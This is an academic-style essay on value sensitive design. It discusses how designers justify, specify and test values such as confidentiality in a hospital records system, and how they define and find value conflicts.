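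The capabilities most relevant to the hospital's flag are health and respectful treatment. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) discusses software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, partly from facts such as a criminal record or a past sexual assault. If doctors trust the score more than what a patient tells them about her own drug use, she suffers *epistemic injustice*, the wrong of not being treated as a source of knowledge. A flag that everyone can see could have the same effect and leave a patient without proper pain relief. Under Jacobs's standard, the team therefore has a reason to reject the flag in that form, however many people want it. Other patients also have a claim to safety under that standard, so the team might still warn the staff on duty about a patient who has recently attacked someone.

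Critics call Nussbaum's list paternalistic because it came from a philosopher rather than from democratic debate. Jacobs answers that Nussbaum kept the items abstract so that citizens could make them specific, and left the list open to revision. She recommends that designers act as "philosopher-investigators", a term from Rutger Claassen, who let research on what people value influence their theory but do not assume that a belief is correct because it is popular. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did this when they based in-depth interviews on the list and then modified it in light of the answers. The theorist still makes the final decision, which is hard to avoid because a list that a majority could rewrite at will could not protect the patients with a history of addiction.

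Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, find this unacceptable in a democracy and propose a procedural standard based on the economist Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach. In their view, the right values for a design are those that survive open discussion among as many of the people concerned as possible. They suggest workshops in which residents, local businesses, public authorities and engineers reason together until they agree on a ranking of values. Because engineers take part, the group can quickly find out whether a value is technically realistic.

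Cenci and Cawthorne discuss a drone that the organisation WeRobotics used to carry medical supplies and blood samples between the Peruvian city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. They ask what would follow if 80% of the local population depended financially on the boats that the drone would replace, even though faster delivery seems plainly good for people's health. Residents might also prefer a road or a bridge. A designer working from a list of universal values could overlook both points, which would probably come up in a workshop with boat workers.

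Cenci and Cawthorne go too far when they say that such discussion avoids confusing what people prefer with what is ethical. Discussion can expose bad reasons. A woman who has recovered from addiction could tell the hospital's workshop how it feels when a nurse doesn't believe her. But even if everyone felt free to speak and the group listened politely, it might still vote for the flag. *What and whose values in design?* (2014), a response to a proposal for building prototypes through dialogue, argues more generally that dialogue alone cannot ensure that ethics enters design. A fair procedure also rests on moral commitments. Cenci and Cawthorne defend their procedure by appealing to autonomy and self-determination, and they do not make these values depend on the outcome of a workshop.

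Van de Poel's collective moral deliberation combines features of both kinds of standard. As in Cenci and Cawthorne's workshops, a group rather than an expert decides. But because he defines values as what people have *reason* to value, the whole group can be mistaken. Delft Design for Values therefore aims for moral acceptability as well as social acceptance. If everyone on the ward approved of the flag, it would be socially accepted, but the team would still have to ask whether fear of a few violent patients is a good reason to mark every patient with a history of addiction. Since van de Poel leaves the ethical theory open, participants who disagree about what counts as a good reason have no further authority to appeal to.

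A hospital could combine these standards by protecting a few things from any majority, such as adequate treatment and equal respect, and leaving the rest to deliberation among patients and staff. Nussbaum's list is abstract enough to allow this, and Cenci and Cawthorne's approach needs some such protection to give a minority a reason to accept the result.

### Universal values and the designer's standpoint

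If some values were universal, designers might use them as a standard without imposing their own views. VSD holds that some values are universal but vary in expression, which Friedman and Kahn call a "middle position". They conclude that a design should be robust enough to protect the value and flexible enough for people to use the design in their own way.

Huits thinks this only shifts the disagreement to what the values mean. Every culture may endorse human dignity, but one takes it to require equal treatment while another uses it to justify keeping women in an inferior position. Jacobs and Huldtgren add that even if research showed that everyone held a value, it would not follow that everyone *should* hold it.

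The middle position is still useful for deciding how to protect a value the team has already accepted. In some families, for example, a patient expects the doctor to discuss a serious diagnosis with her eldest son first. The hospital could respect this by letting each patient name the person who receives the news. Letting the son block her access to her own record against her will would not respect her. Both settings adapt to a local custom, so the team can distinguish them only by making a moral judgement about what respect requires.

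Other critics worry more about experts who are too confident in their own standard than about the lack of one. In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that ready-made classifications can make designers less sensitive to the values people express. They wanted researchers to begin with values as people experience them in daily life. On this view, the hospital's team should spend time with patients who avoid treatment before labelling their problem "privacy".

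Alan Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Michael Muller made a related criticism in 2012. They argued that VSD does not need to take a position on whether any values are universal. They also objected to the *disembodied voice* in which VSD researchers often write, as if no particular person had chosen the values or interpreted the interviews. This style makes the researchers seem more authoritative and impartial than is justified.

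Jacobs and Huldtgren believe that naming an ethical theory solves this problem too, because readers can then see where the researchers' judgements come from. But a theory can make the experts harder to contradict. A ward clerk who can tell designers that they have misunderstood her job may not feel able to challenge their reading of Nussbaum. Jacobs and Huldtgren partly anticipate this by requiring a theory that people without training in ethics can understand and apply.

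The worry is greater with a values advocate, whose task, according to *Ethics and Values in Design*, is to deliberately build values into a design as well as to discover and clarify them. An advocate in the hospital could stop the addiction flag, but she could also override patients on a matter they understand better than she does. She would have less power to override them if she had to give her reasons to a group that included patients and could reject those reasons.

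Some teachers include the designer's standpoint in the analysis. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) uses the live display of the university plaza as a classroom example. Its stakeholder table lists the research team, with its own values, alongside the office workers and passers-by. Such a table helps readers notice bias, but it does not show that the values in it are good.

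### The reply from VSD's authors

The fullest reply is *Value sensitive design as a formative framework* (Hendry, Friedman and Ballard, 2021). A *prescriptive* framework tells designers which steps to follow. Hendry and colleagues give the IEEE 7000 standard, then a draft, as an example. Value sensitive design is *formative*, meaning it guides designers' attention but leaves the sequence of actions to them. They compare it to a compass for unfamiliar country. In their view, an overly specific approach may prescribe actions that do not fit the situation and do more harm than good, while an overly open one gives designers too little guidance.

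This is a good reason for not fixing the order of interviews and workshops, but it is a weaker answer to Huits, who asks on what grounds a team may reject a value. A designer can follow such guidance faithfully without knowing whether the goal is worthwhile. Friedman and Hendry let teams adopt a moral framework if they need one, but a team that has not noticed a problem with the addiction flag will not think it needs one.

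The critics exaggerate when they describe VSD as morally uncommitted. Hendry and colleagues say that designers must address the interests of indirect as well as direct stakeholders, and they acknowledge that such commitments are normative. A hospital that followed this rule would have to consider how the flag affects the patients it marks, even if none had come forward for an interview. However, the rule does not specify which of the stakeholders' wishes the team should grant.

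### Where to draw the line around stakeholders

Designers can follow Hendry and colleagues' rule only if they can say who the stakeholders are, which is hard when almost anyone can count as an indirect one. Huits objects that VSD has no clear method for identifying stakeholders and no threshold for how much input from them is enough. Hendry and colleagues advise teams to decide which stakeholders to emphasise and which to set aside when resources are short. In the same article, they widen the category, which makes a team's reasons for setting someone aside more important. Debates about racism have led them to consider people's identities as well as their roles, and debates about the moral standing of nature have led them to consider wolves, rivers and even stars.

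Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, use imaginary cases to test VSD's notion of a stakeholder. They imagine judges who, when sentencing, consult software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. They attribute two rules to VSD: a person is a stakeholder if and only if she interacts with the system or is affected by it, and designers should value her perspective if and only if she is a stakeholder. They then test these rules by changing who the person is.

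The definition of a stakeholder sensibly includes a judge who uses the software. It also includes the owner of a for-profit prison, because he earns more if the software overestimates the risk and judges send more people to prison. Ajmani and colleagues find it absurd to value his perspective and conclude that the definition is too broad.

Ajmani and colleagues also consider the rules too narrow, because a legislator who never uses the software and feels no effect from it would not count as a stakeholder. Unhappy voters could remove her, so one might argue that the software does affect her. To rule out such replies, they imagine a "divine alien legislator", properly elected by the people of Earth, who lives light years away and cannot be affected by anything that happens here. Many people would think that designers should consult this legislator, but the rules exclude it.

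The cases show that being affected by a system is different from having a legitimate say in its design. They damage VSD less than they seem to, because the second rule is stricter than VSD's practice. VSD allows designers to consult unaffected people, such as a lawyer who understands medical confidentiality. Designers can also consider the prison owner's interests without granting his wishes. Knowing that someone profits when the software makes a particular mistake helps designers guard against that person's influence.

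Ajmani and colleagues suggest a new definition, under which designers should value the perspective of anyone to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They say that this excludes the prison owner, to whom the system owes nothing beyond what it owes everybody, and includes the alien, because voters elected it to make policy. But the election gives the alien authority over the system, which does not mean that the system owes the alien anything. The contractual part of the definition would also let the prison owner back in if he paid for the software. In the hospital, the new definition would include an insurer because it has a contract, while a patient's sister, whose inherited disease appears in his record, would have to prove that the hospital owes her something.

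They also try adding critical race theory, which studies how law and institutions sustain racial inequality. In the version they use, designers should give priority to systematically marginalised groups. A convicted man from a racial minority then takes priority over the prison owner, and anyone who disagrees knows which theory to challenge. This works better than the test of obligation because it gives a moral reason for the ranking. But it ranks people who are already on the list and doesn't settle where the list should end.

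Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking separately whose interests could suffer and whose advice or permission they need. The sister belongs on the hospital's list because a leak could harm her, and the data protection regulator belongs there because it has legal authority, even though the software will never affect its staff. The prison owner's claim fails because nobody has a right to profit from mistaken sentences, although he has the same right as anyone else to accurate records about himself. The reason to exclude him is therefore what he wants, not who he is, so deciding who counts as a stakeholder requires the same moral judgement as deciding which values to accept.

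Others are missing because nobody invited them. The opioid scores that Pozzi and Tacq discuss grew out of simpler systems for tracking patients' data, so there was no single starting point at which a design team could have invited patients. Pozzi and Tacq want groups with little formal influence, such as patient activists, to be able to use VSD's methods on existing technology. They cite Turkopticon, a tool that adds workers' reviews to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The reviews help other workers decide whether to take a task, and Turkopticon's designers asked workers for their views. Patients whom the hospital had flagged could similarly collect examples of doctors dismissing their pain and present them to the team that maintains the records system.

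## Turning a value into software requirements

A hospital's design team can agree that confidentiality deserves protection, but a programmer still needs to know which fields a receptionist can see and how long a screen stays on. Van de Poel describes two steps for getting from a value to requirements. *Conceptualisation* means saying what a value is, largely independently of the project. *Specification* means translating the value into norms and design requirements for a particular project. Someone who has never worked in a hospital could do much of the conceptualisation, but specification requires people who know details such as how a ward hands over its patients.

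Designers can easily skip conceptualisation because everyone already knows the word for the value. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by van de Poel, quotes an example from Helen Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system are required to build in privacy, so they let only specific, authorised staff open each field. A philosophical critic might object that privacy is control over information about oneself, in which case only the patient should have access by default. Either design could work exactly as intended and still fail to provide privacy under the other definition.

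### Three conceptions of privacy

A *conception* is one way of understanding a value. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of the privacy of personal information and shows how each would change an e-health app.

On the first conception, privacy is *secrecy*, which a person has as long as others don't know their personal information. The app should then collect only the personal data its main functions need, store it anonymously where possible, and delete it after some time.

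On the second view, privacy is *control* over what one shares, with whom and for what purposes. European data protection law often expresses this idea as informed consent. The app then needs an interface where users can make and revise these choices, and a database that records them.

The third conception is Nissenbaum's *contextual integrity*, on which information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Most people think it appropriate for their doctor to have their medical data, but not for their employer to have it. Stating such a norm fully means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. The designers must establish these norms before they build the app, and then make the app handle data accordingly.

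Suppose the app records blood pressure at home and an insurer asks for the readings. An app designed for secrecy would store few readings to share. One designed for control would share them if the patient had ticked a consent box. One designed for contextual integrity might withhold them even with that consent, if the accepted norm is that readings stay between patients and their clinic.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, argue that designers should first decide what function a concept should perform, then choose the conception that performs it best. They illustrate how much depends on this choice with the example of control over autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow assumes that a person is responsible for what a weapon does only if she can causally influence it, which an autonomous weapon rules out. Johannes Himmelreich requires only that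 the outcome track a person's decisions, so that it would occur if she gave a certain order and not otherwise. No autonomous weapon can meet a requirement for control under Sparrow's conception, but engineers could try to build one that meets it under Himmelreich's.

The function of medical confidentiality is presumably to let people tell a doctor embarrassing things without fearing the consequences. Nissenbaum (2007) similarly holds that a hospital's roles and norms make sense largely in light of its purposes of relieving illness and promoting health. Secrecy fits the function of confidentiality badly, because the patient wants the doctor to know. Control fits it better, though a frightened patient who has to approve every recipient may shut out someone she needs. Contextual integrity seems to fit best, but a manager who thought confidentiality was meant to protect the hospital from lawsuits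 might choose differently. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven accept that people can criticise a concept's function on moral grounds, so their method makes the moral argument more explicit but doesn't replace it.

### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's *values hierarchy* is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In his best-known example, housing for hens, the value is animal welfare and one norm is that hens should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of at least 40 centimetres over 65% of the area.

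One norm usually needs several requirements. In the textbook chapter *Designing for Values*, Schultz-Bergin lists four for hens' living space, including room at the feeding trough and a floor that isn't too steep. One requirement can also serve several norms. For example, perch size affects both resting and living space.

The Delft Design for Values Institute objects that the diagram has no place for conceptualisation, or working out what a value means, and proposes a fourth level for it. That seems right, because the requirements depend on that meaning. A team that takes animal welfare to mean that hens can do what they would do in nature has to give them somewhere to scratch, while a team that takes it to mean freedom from stress would start by measuring stress.

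Read downwards, the hierarchy answers the question "what does this value require here?" For confidentiality in the hospital, the team might adopt this conception: what patients disclose for their care reaches only people who need it for that care, unless the patient agrees or the law demands otherwise. The norms and requirements could then look like this (the figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to find its own):

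| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff open only the records of patients they are treating | The software opens a record only if the duty roster or a referral connects the employee with the patient | Try 500 records from unconnected accounts; every attempt must fail |
| Anyone who makes an exception has to account for it | An emergency button opens the record, stores the doctor's reason and notifies the privacy officer within a minute | Press the button on 50 test records and count the notices |
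| People see only the part of a record that their job requires | Billing accounts show dates, treatment codes and insurance details, but no clinical notes | Plant an unusual phrase in the notes, then look for it on every screen, printout and export a billing clerk can reach |
| Nobody learns about a patient by accident | A screen locks within ten seconds after an employee removes her card | Remove the card at every type of workstation and time the lock |
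| Patients can find out who has looked | The patient's online account lists each opening within 24 hours, with the employee's role | Open a test record from ten accounts and compare the list |

Schultz-Bergin adds that the norms must together be a sufficient response to the value. The team can check this by looking for a way to obey all five norms and still betray a patient. For example, a doctor who is properly treating a patient could describe the case to her husband. The hierarchy therefore needs another norm, that staff keep what they read to themselves. No software can enforce this norm, so the requirements under it will concern contracts and training.

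A team can also read the hierarchy upwards, asking of each requirement, "for the sake of what is this required?" Suppose the old system shows every patient's religion on the first screen. Someone might remember that the chaplain wanted it and that the kitchen uses it to plan meals, so the team can show the field only to the chaplain and the kitchen. If nobody can think of a reason, the team can drop the requirement. The team can keep asking above the level of norms. For example, it can ask why privacy matters and answer that moral autonomy depends on it. At the lecture, van de Poel said that such reasoning ends either in a fundamental value or in a network of values that justify one another.

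The hierarchy doesn't help a team decide whether to build the product at all. An audience member asked whether anyone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage, and van de Poel conceded that his approach did not cover this. Similarly, a hospital could draw up an excellent hierarchy for a database it shouldn't have.

### Why the steps are not deductions

The importance of confidentiality and all the facts about the hospital do not together determine whether screens should lock after ten seconds or twenty. Whoever chooses the figure adds a judgement, so the requirement is not deduced from the value. Judgements about how much space is enough for a hen also differ. Van de Poel's example uses 450 square centimetres per hen, while European rules that came fully into force in 2012 require at least 750 in the cages they still allow, including space for a nest. IoF2020's *How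 do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farming technology, accordingly describes the move from one level to the next as translation.

There are still bad translations. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions from the philosopher Henry Richardson for one norm to count as a specification of another:

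1. Everything that satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, if one reads both as allowing no exceptions.
2. The specific norm adds substance, such as who must act, when, where or by what means. Rearranging the logic or making an exception is not enough.
3. The additions are relevant to the general norm.

The requirement "No patient data leaves the hospital's own network" is easy to test, but it fails the first condition as a specification of confidentiality. The billing clerk can read about her neighbour's psychiatric admission without any data leaving the network.

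IoF2020's own hierarchy for autonomy can fail in a less obvious way. One of its norms is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and the suggested requirements are to reveal the available options, give information about them and show their pros and cons. A program could meet all these requirements and still steer people by preselecting one option. IoF2020 offers the requirements only as examples, and adding one about defaults would prevent this.

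Few single requirements would meet Richardson's first condition. A locked screen, for example, doesn't stop a doctor from gossiping. The condition makes more sense when applied to all the requirements under a norm together. Whether requirements meet it can also depend on facts about the system. The requirement "The screen shows every allergy that could kill the patient" doesn't cover allergies that only cause rashes, but if the database keeps all allergies in one list, any screen that shows the deadly ones will show the rest. If an update split the list, the requirement would no longer be adequate.

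Furlan objects that several specifications may satisfy Richardson's conditions, and that choosing between them seems to bring back the intuitive weighing of principles that specification was supposed to reduce. The objection is fair, but having several adequate specifications can also help designers, since switching to another one sometimes removes a conflict between values.

He also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rules always have an *open texture*, meaning that people have to interpret them in cases the wording doesn't settle. It may be unclear, for example, whether a pharmacist who checks a dose or a student on a ward round is "treating" the patient. A nurse who reads the rule on paper can use her judgement, but software applies whatever answer the programmer gave. Furlan goes further and argues that no finite set of rules can capture morality, because too many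 circumstances can change what an act amounts to. Even if he is right, the hospital can do without a rule for every case as long as it has a way to pass unforeseen cases to a person, which is what the emergency button and the privacy officer are for.

His objection that a specification cannot both respect the original norm and change its content seems weaker, because a norm can gain content without permitting anything it originally forbade. The real danger is that a team keeps the detailed requirement and forgets the general norm, so nobody notices when the requirement no longer serves that norm.

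### Strategies and tactics from software engineering

Software engineers have developed catalogues of intermediate steps, so that a team doesn't have to invent every requirement itself. The best-known catalogue for privacy comes from the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who derived eight *privacy design strategies* from data protection law. Hoepman (2013), in *Privacy Design Strategies and Patterns*, illustrates the first four with a database table that has a row for each person and a column for each attribute:

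| Strategy | Aim | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Don't ask for a patient's employer |
| Separate | Process data in different places | Keep psychiatric notes in their own database |
| Aggregate | Use the least detail possible | Give planners the number of admissions, not the names |
| Hide | Don't store data in plain view | Encrypt the records |
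| Inform | Tell people when one processes their data | Notify a patient when a new clinic gets access |
| Control | Give people a say in how and when this happens | Let patients choose which relatives may see results |
| Enforce | Have a privacy policy and apply it | Refuse access without a link to the patient |
| Demonstrate | Show that one complies | Keep logs that an auditor can check |

*Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2022) uses the name "abstract" for the strategy Hoepman had earlier called "aggregate". Other researchers have divided each strategy into smaller *tactics*. Tactics for hiding data include restricting access to it, mixing or obscuring it, and breaking its link to a person.

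A team using the catalogue still has to decide what it means by privacy. Minimising and hiding data suit a view of privacy as secrecy, while informing people and giving them control suit a view of privacy as control. A team that favours contextual integrity would rely heavily on enforcement, but the instruction to "have a policy and apply it" doesn't specify what the policy should be.

*Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics* (Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of tactics to other values. A *value tactic* is a concrete design decision that upholds a particular value. The paper combines tactics with *traceability*, which means recording the links from a value through requirements to code and tests. A later programmer could see from such a link that a delay in the hospital's search is there to discourage browsing. The paper presents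 this as a vision with a research agenda, so it is not yet evidence that the links keep values from getting lost.

The values can also come from a law. In *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026) studied the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates *gatekeepers*, companies that control very large platforms. They labelled the problems, intentions and values in the Act's 109 recitals (the explanations that precede its articles), grouped the results into eight strategies and checked that these covered the gatekeepers' obligations. They then read about 650 pages of compliance reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta and extracted 15 tactics.

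Five of the eight strategies concern opt-in personalisation, changeable defaults, equal access to the platform's features, equal ranking and transparent advertising. The other three let users take their data elsewhere, businesses get at their own data, and competitors obtain anonymised data for training algorithms. Equal access is the clearest example of how a value is turned into code. The value is fairness, the strategy is to give every service the same access as the platform's own, and one tactic is to let users install apps from other stores and websites. The architects then have to support other ways of installing software while keeping the device secure.

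The companies mostly chose similar tactics, but they differed over equal access. Android was already fairly open, while on iOS developers must request deeper access and meet Apple's conditions. The same strategy can therefore lead to quite different software, as expected if the steps from a value to software requirements are not deductions. Outsiders can also check some values better than others. Gatekeepers must give advertisers enough data to verify an advertisement's price and performance independently, but for rankings, communicating the criteria seems to be enough.

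The tactics come from the companies' own accounts, which aren't enough to show that the platforms became fairer. The Act also treats fairness narrowly, as a balance between the rights and obligations of a platform and its business users. A hospital that borrowed these strategies to be fair to patients would first have to ask whether it meant the same thing by fairness.

Little research has been done on this step. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (Alidoosti, Lago and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 studies selected from 623 articles on ethics in software engineering. According to Stiehle and colleagues, the review found only two studies that considered how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements. It probably leaves out much of the philosophical work on the question, but its finding suggests that a hospital's programmers will find little tested guidance in their own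 field.

### Testing whether a prototype realises the value

Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it properly, and then how well it handles unintended or unexpected use. Tests may also reveal side effects that make other values relevant. The hospital team can take its first tests from the table of requirements, but passing them would show only that the software meets the requirements the team wrote.

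To test a norm, the team has to watch what people do. In 2011 a medical centre in Tucson dismissed three support workers and a contract nurse for opening the records of the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords after she was shot. The hospital could tell staff that test records exist, then run the prototype on one ward with the record of an invented footballer added. If the clerks reach his notes through a shared login or a forgotten printout, the norm has failed even though the software may have met every requirement, so the team has to add one.

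The team should also look at how staff use the emergency button. If doctors press it to open a third of all records, the roster is probably out of date or they are using the button as a shortcut. A fall in recorded snooping could mean that staff are snooping less or that they are now doing it under a colleague's name.

To test the value itself, the team could return to its function by explaining to patients who can see what and asking whether they would still leave anything out when talking to a doctor. If many would, even though staff obey all the norms, patients may not believe the explanation, or they may want more control than the team's conception of the value gave them. Interviews could distinguish between these possibilities. If patients want more control, the team would need to return to the top of the hierarchy.

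Testing each component separately is not enough, because a value can fail through the way the parts work together. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that the discussion at van de Poel's lecture raised this as an unsolved difficulty, since the hierarchy breaks a value down into requirements for components, but only the whole system can be judged by whether it realises the value. In the hospital, the list of who has opened a record could work exactly as specified and show a woman that a cancer nurse looked at hers. If her husband sees this on her phone, a feature meant to protect her reveals her cancer to him.

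## What a value conflict is

A list of everyone who has opened a woman's record helps her hold staff to account, but it can also reveal her cancer to her husband. Whether the hospital keeps the list or removes it, she loses something. Van de Poel uses three conditions to define when a choice like this is a *value conflict*:

1. Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
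2. At least two of these values select different options as best.
3. No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large.

In his example, a car designer who cares about both safety and freedom has to choose a seat belt system. Safety means a lower risk of death or injury in a crash, and freedom means people decide for themselves whether to wear the belt.

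| System | Safety | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belt | Worst | Best |
| Belt with an irritating noise until the driver fastens it | Middle | Middle |
| Car that won't start until the driver fastens the belt | Best | Worst |

The choice meets all three conditions. The car that won't start is best for safety, the ordinary belt is best for freedom, and hardly anyone believes that either value trumps the other. If safety trumped freedom, the designer would have to accept any restriction on drivers that reduced risk even slightly, such as limiting cars to walking pace. The noise may be a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because it isn't the best option for either value.

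Many of the hospital's choices fail one of the conditions for a value conflict. If two encryption programs differ only in how hard they are to break, confidentiality is the only relevant value. If tapping a card is faster than typing a password and harder to misuse, the card is better for both patient safety and confidentiality. If the hospital always puts patient safety ahead of the look of a screen, it can rank the layouts by safety and use their looks only to break ties.

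One value can be much more important than another without always overriding it. Saving an unconscious patient clearly outweighs the patient's wish to hide an old psychiatric admission from the emergency doctor. But the hospital would not publish all its records online to save a few seconds in one emergency every ten years. Giving the doctor access is therefore an easy decision, but it still involves a value conflict. A team that has listed its conflicts still has to work out which ones are difficult. Some may be difficult because the values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

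*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition for self-driving vehicles, in which a value conflict exists whenever every available option compromises some relevant value. Suppose the only two login systems the hospital can afford are both slow and easy to misuse, but one is better in both respects. Van de Poel's definition would not count this as a conflict, and the hospital knows which system to buy. The broader definition would, which gives the hospital a reason to keep looking for a third system.

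### Moral dilemmas

The British philosopher Bernard Williams characterised a *moral dilemma* by three statements: a person ought to do *a*, she ought to do *b*, and she cannot do both. A value conflict resembles a moral dilemma in that *a* is best by one value, *b* is best by another, neither value trumps the other, and nobody can choose both. But "this car is the safest" does not imply "the designer ought to build this car", and van de Poel gives two reasons why.

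A value conflict need not be a dilemma, in which a person fails to do something she ought to do whichever option she takes. First, what people ought to do depends on everything relevant to the choice, and safety is only part of that. A single value could settle the choice only if it trumped the others, which the definition of a value conflict excludes. Second, inferring what someone ought to do from what is best assumes a duty to choose whatever brings about the most value. Many people reject this assumption, and without it a designer who chooses the irritating noise may have done nothing wrong.

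Taken strictly, the first of these reasons leaves little room for dilemmas. If "ought" always expresses a verdict on everything relevant, two opposite verdicts can hardly both be correct, so some philosophers deny that dilemmas exist. Van de Poel accepts that a value conflict can be a dilemma when nobody can meet all the moral obligations involved. Suppose a patient's sister tells his doctor in confidence that he once threatened to kill himself, and the doctor writes this in his record. The hospital has also promised patients that they can read their whole record online. The hospital ought to show him the note and also ought to hide it. Most conflicts in the records system are milder. If screens lock after fifteen seconds, when ten would be better for confidentiality and twenty for convenience, the hospital probably breaks no obligation.

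A clash can also involve only one value. Two sisters may carry the same inherited mutation, and one may want the result in her medical record while the other fears that doctors will draw conclusions about her from it. Respecting one sister's autonomy limits the other's. Van de Poel's definition of a value conflict requires two values, so it excludes this case, but the designers face much the same problem. A team that looked only for conflicts between different values would miss it.

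### Disagreements between stakeholders

A lighter car uses less energy, but saving weight makes it harder to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. A designer working alone would face this conflict between sustainability and safety. Van de Poel distinguishes it from cases in which stakeholders have different views about values, which can happen in at least four ways. In the hospital, they might look like this:

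| Subject of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a value is relevant | The research director wants the records system to advance medical knowledge. A patients' group replies that the system is there for patients' care and nothing else. |
| How important it is compared with others | An emergency doctor and the patients' group care about both speed and confidentiality, but the doctor puts speed first. |
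| Its conception | The head of security thinks of privacy as keeping information secret from outsiders, and the patients' group thinks of it as patients' control over who sees what. |
| Its specification | Two ward managers agree that only people treating a patient should open her record, but only one of them would include a student on the ward round. |

People easily mistake one kind of disagreement for another. The head of security and the patients' group could spend a whole meeting arguing about how much privacy matters, although both would rate it ten out of ten. They would make more progress by asking each other what they mean by the word. People may also disagree about facts, such as whether the duty-roster check delays doctors by two seconds or twenty. In that case, they need to measure the delay before they discuss values.

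A disagreement about which value matters more affects the design only if the values conflict. If one login is best for both speed and confidentiality, the doctor and the patients' group will both choose it, whichever value they rank higher. A hospital where everyone agreed on all four points could still have to choose between a faster system and a more private one.

### Trade-offs, conflicts and tensions

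VSD researchers first wrote about design trade-offs, then value conflicts, and most recently value tensions. According to Friedman and Hendry, each term leads designers to look for different solutions. Their example is privacy, in the sense of being left alone, and security, in the sense of having someone watch over you.

Designers who see a *trade-off* expect that supporting privacy will weaken security, so they look for an acceptable loss. Calling it a *conflict* means that the values may oppose each other, but leaves open whether supporting one must weaken the other. An office network with no wireless connection and no link to the internet could provide both privacy and security, although it might be impractical for people who need remote access. Designers who see a *tension* look for a balance that keeps each value intact. For example, they might allow anonymity for some types of information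 and require a known source for others.

Friedman and Hendry prefer "tension" because they have found that it encourages the widest range of ideas. This is plausible, but it rests on their experience, not on a comparison of teams that used different words. "Conflict" and "tension" also differ little in meaning, since both allow solutions that serve both values. The gentler word also risks obscuring what is lost. If the hospital puts psychiatric notes behind an emergency button, it may say that it has balanced confidentiality and safety, but when a doctor opens a patient's notes in an emergency, that patient still loses some confidentiality.

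"Tension" also covers situations that van de Poel treats separately. A tension can arise within one person who wants both to be reachable by phone and to work undisturbed, or between people or groups who want different things. It can also change over time. A patient looking for a job may want as few people as possible to know about her illness, but ten years later, when she is often in hospital, she may be tired of explaining it to every new doctor.

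*Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do*, a Delft Design for Values Institute post about one of the institute's meetings, argues that designers can resolve conflicts by redesigning practices and the technologies that shape them, without putting one value above another. Jeroen van den Hoven, for example, opposes carelessly sacrificing privacy for security, or the reverse, and wants designers to explore systems that respect both.

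Whether values conflict does depend on the available options. Confidentiality and emergency care are compatible in principle, but they conflict in the hospital partly because its old software shows either the whole record or nothing. Still, the claim that values never conflict as such is too strong. Van de Poel says only that *most* values do not. If a patient has a right to know exactly who opened her record, and a nurse has a right to stay anonymous to that patient, no software can fully respect both. A defender could reply that these rights are specifications of accountability and privacy, and that the values themselves remain compatible. But the same reply could be made about any conflict, which makes the claim impossible to test. The claim is more useful as advice to look for another design before deciding which value to sacrifice.

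### Finding conflicts early

*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) notes that VSD's stakeholder analysis, which links each group's benefits and harms to values, can also reveal conflicts before anyone writes code. For the list of who has opened a patient's record, the team might write "accountability" next to the patient who catches a snooper, "privacy" next to the patient whose husband sees her phone, and "safety" next to a nurse whose name an angry patient now knows. The list supports accountability but threatens privacy and safety. The analysis takes few resources, but the team will miss the privacy risk from the husband unless someone thinks of him.

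Computers can help find value conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a method that turns stakeholders' values into goals, and the goals into rules written in SLEEC. This language is close to ordinary English, and its name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". A program then checks whether a system could follow all the rules at once. Suppose one hospital rule is to refuse every request from staff with no recorded link to the patient, and another is to open any record within five seconds for a doctor handling an emergency. The software cannot obey both rules when a doctor from another ward, who has no recorded link to the patient, helps in an emergency.

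This kind of check finds requirements that have the form of Williams's dilemma. It can miss an ordinary value conflict, because two values may favour different designs that both obey every rule. For example, if the rules allow a screen to lock after any delay between ten and twenty seconds, the program detects no conflict, even though a shorter delay is better for confidentiality and a longer one is more convenient.

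Rakow and colleagues propose searching for situations that cause trouble. Developers begin with rough assumptions about what stakeholders value and build a simple model of each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions. A program searches the model for situations in which no action is clearly best. The developers show these to stakeholders, revise the model based on their comments, and repeat. For example, a self-driving car might pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten him. Showing cyclists the scene on different road surfaces and in different light could reveal that they also mind noise and splashing water.

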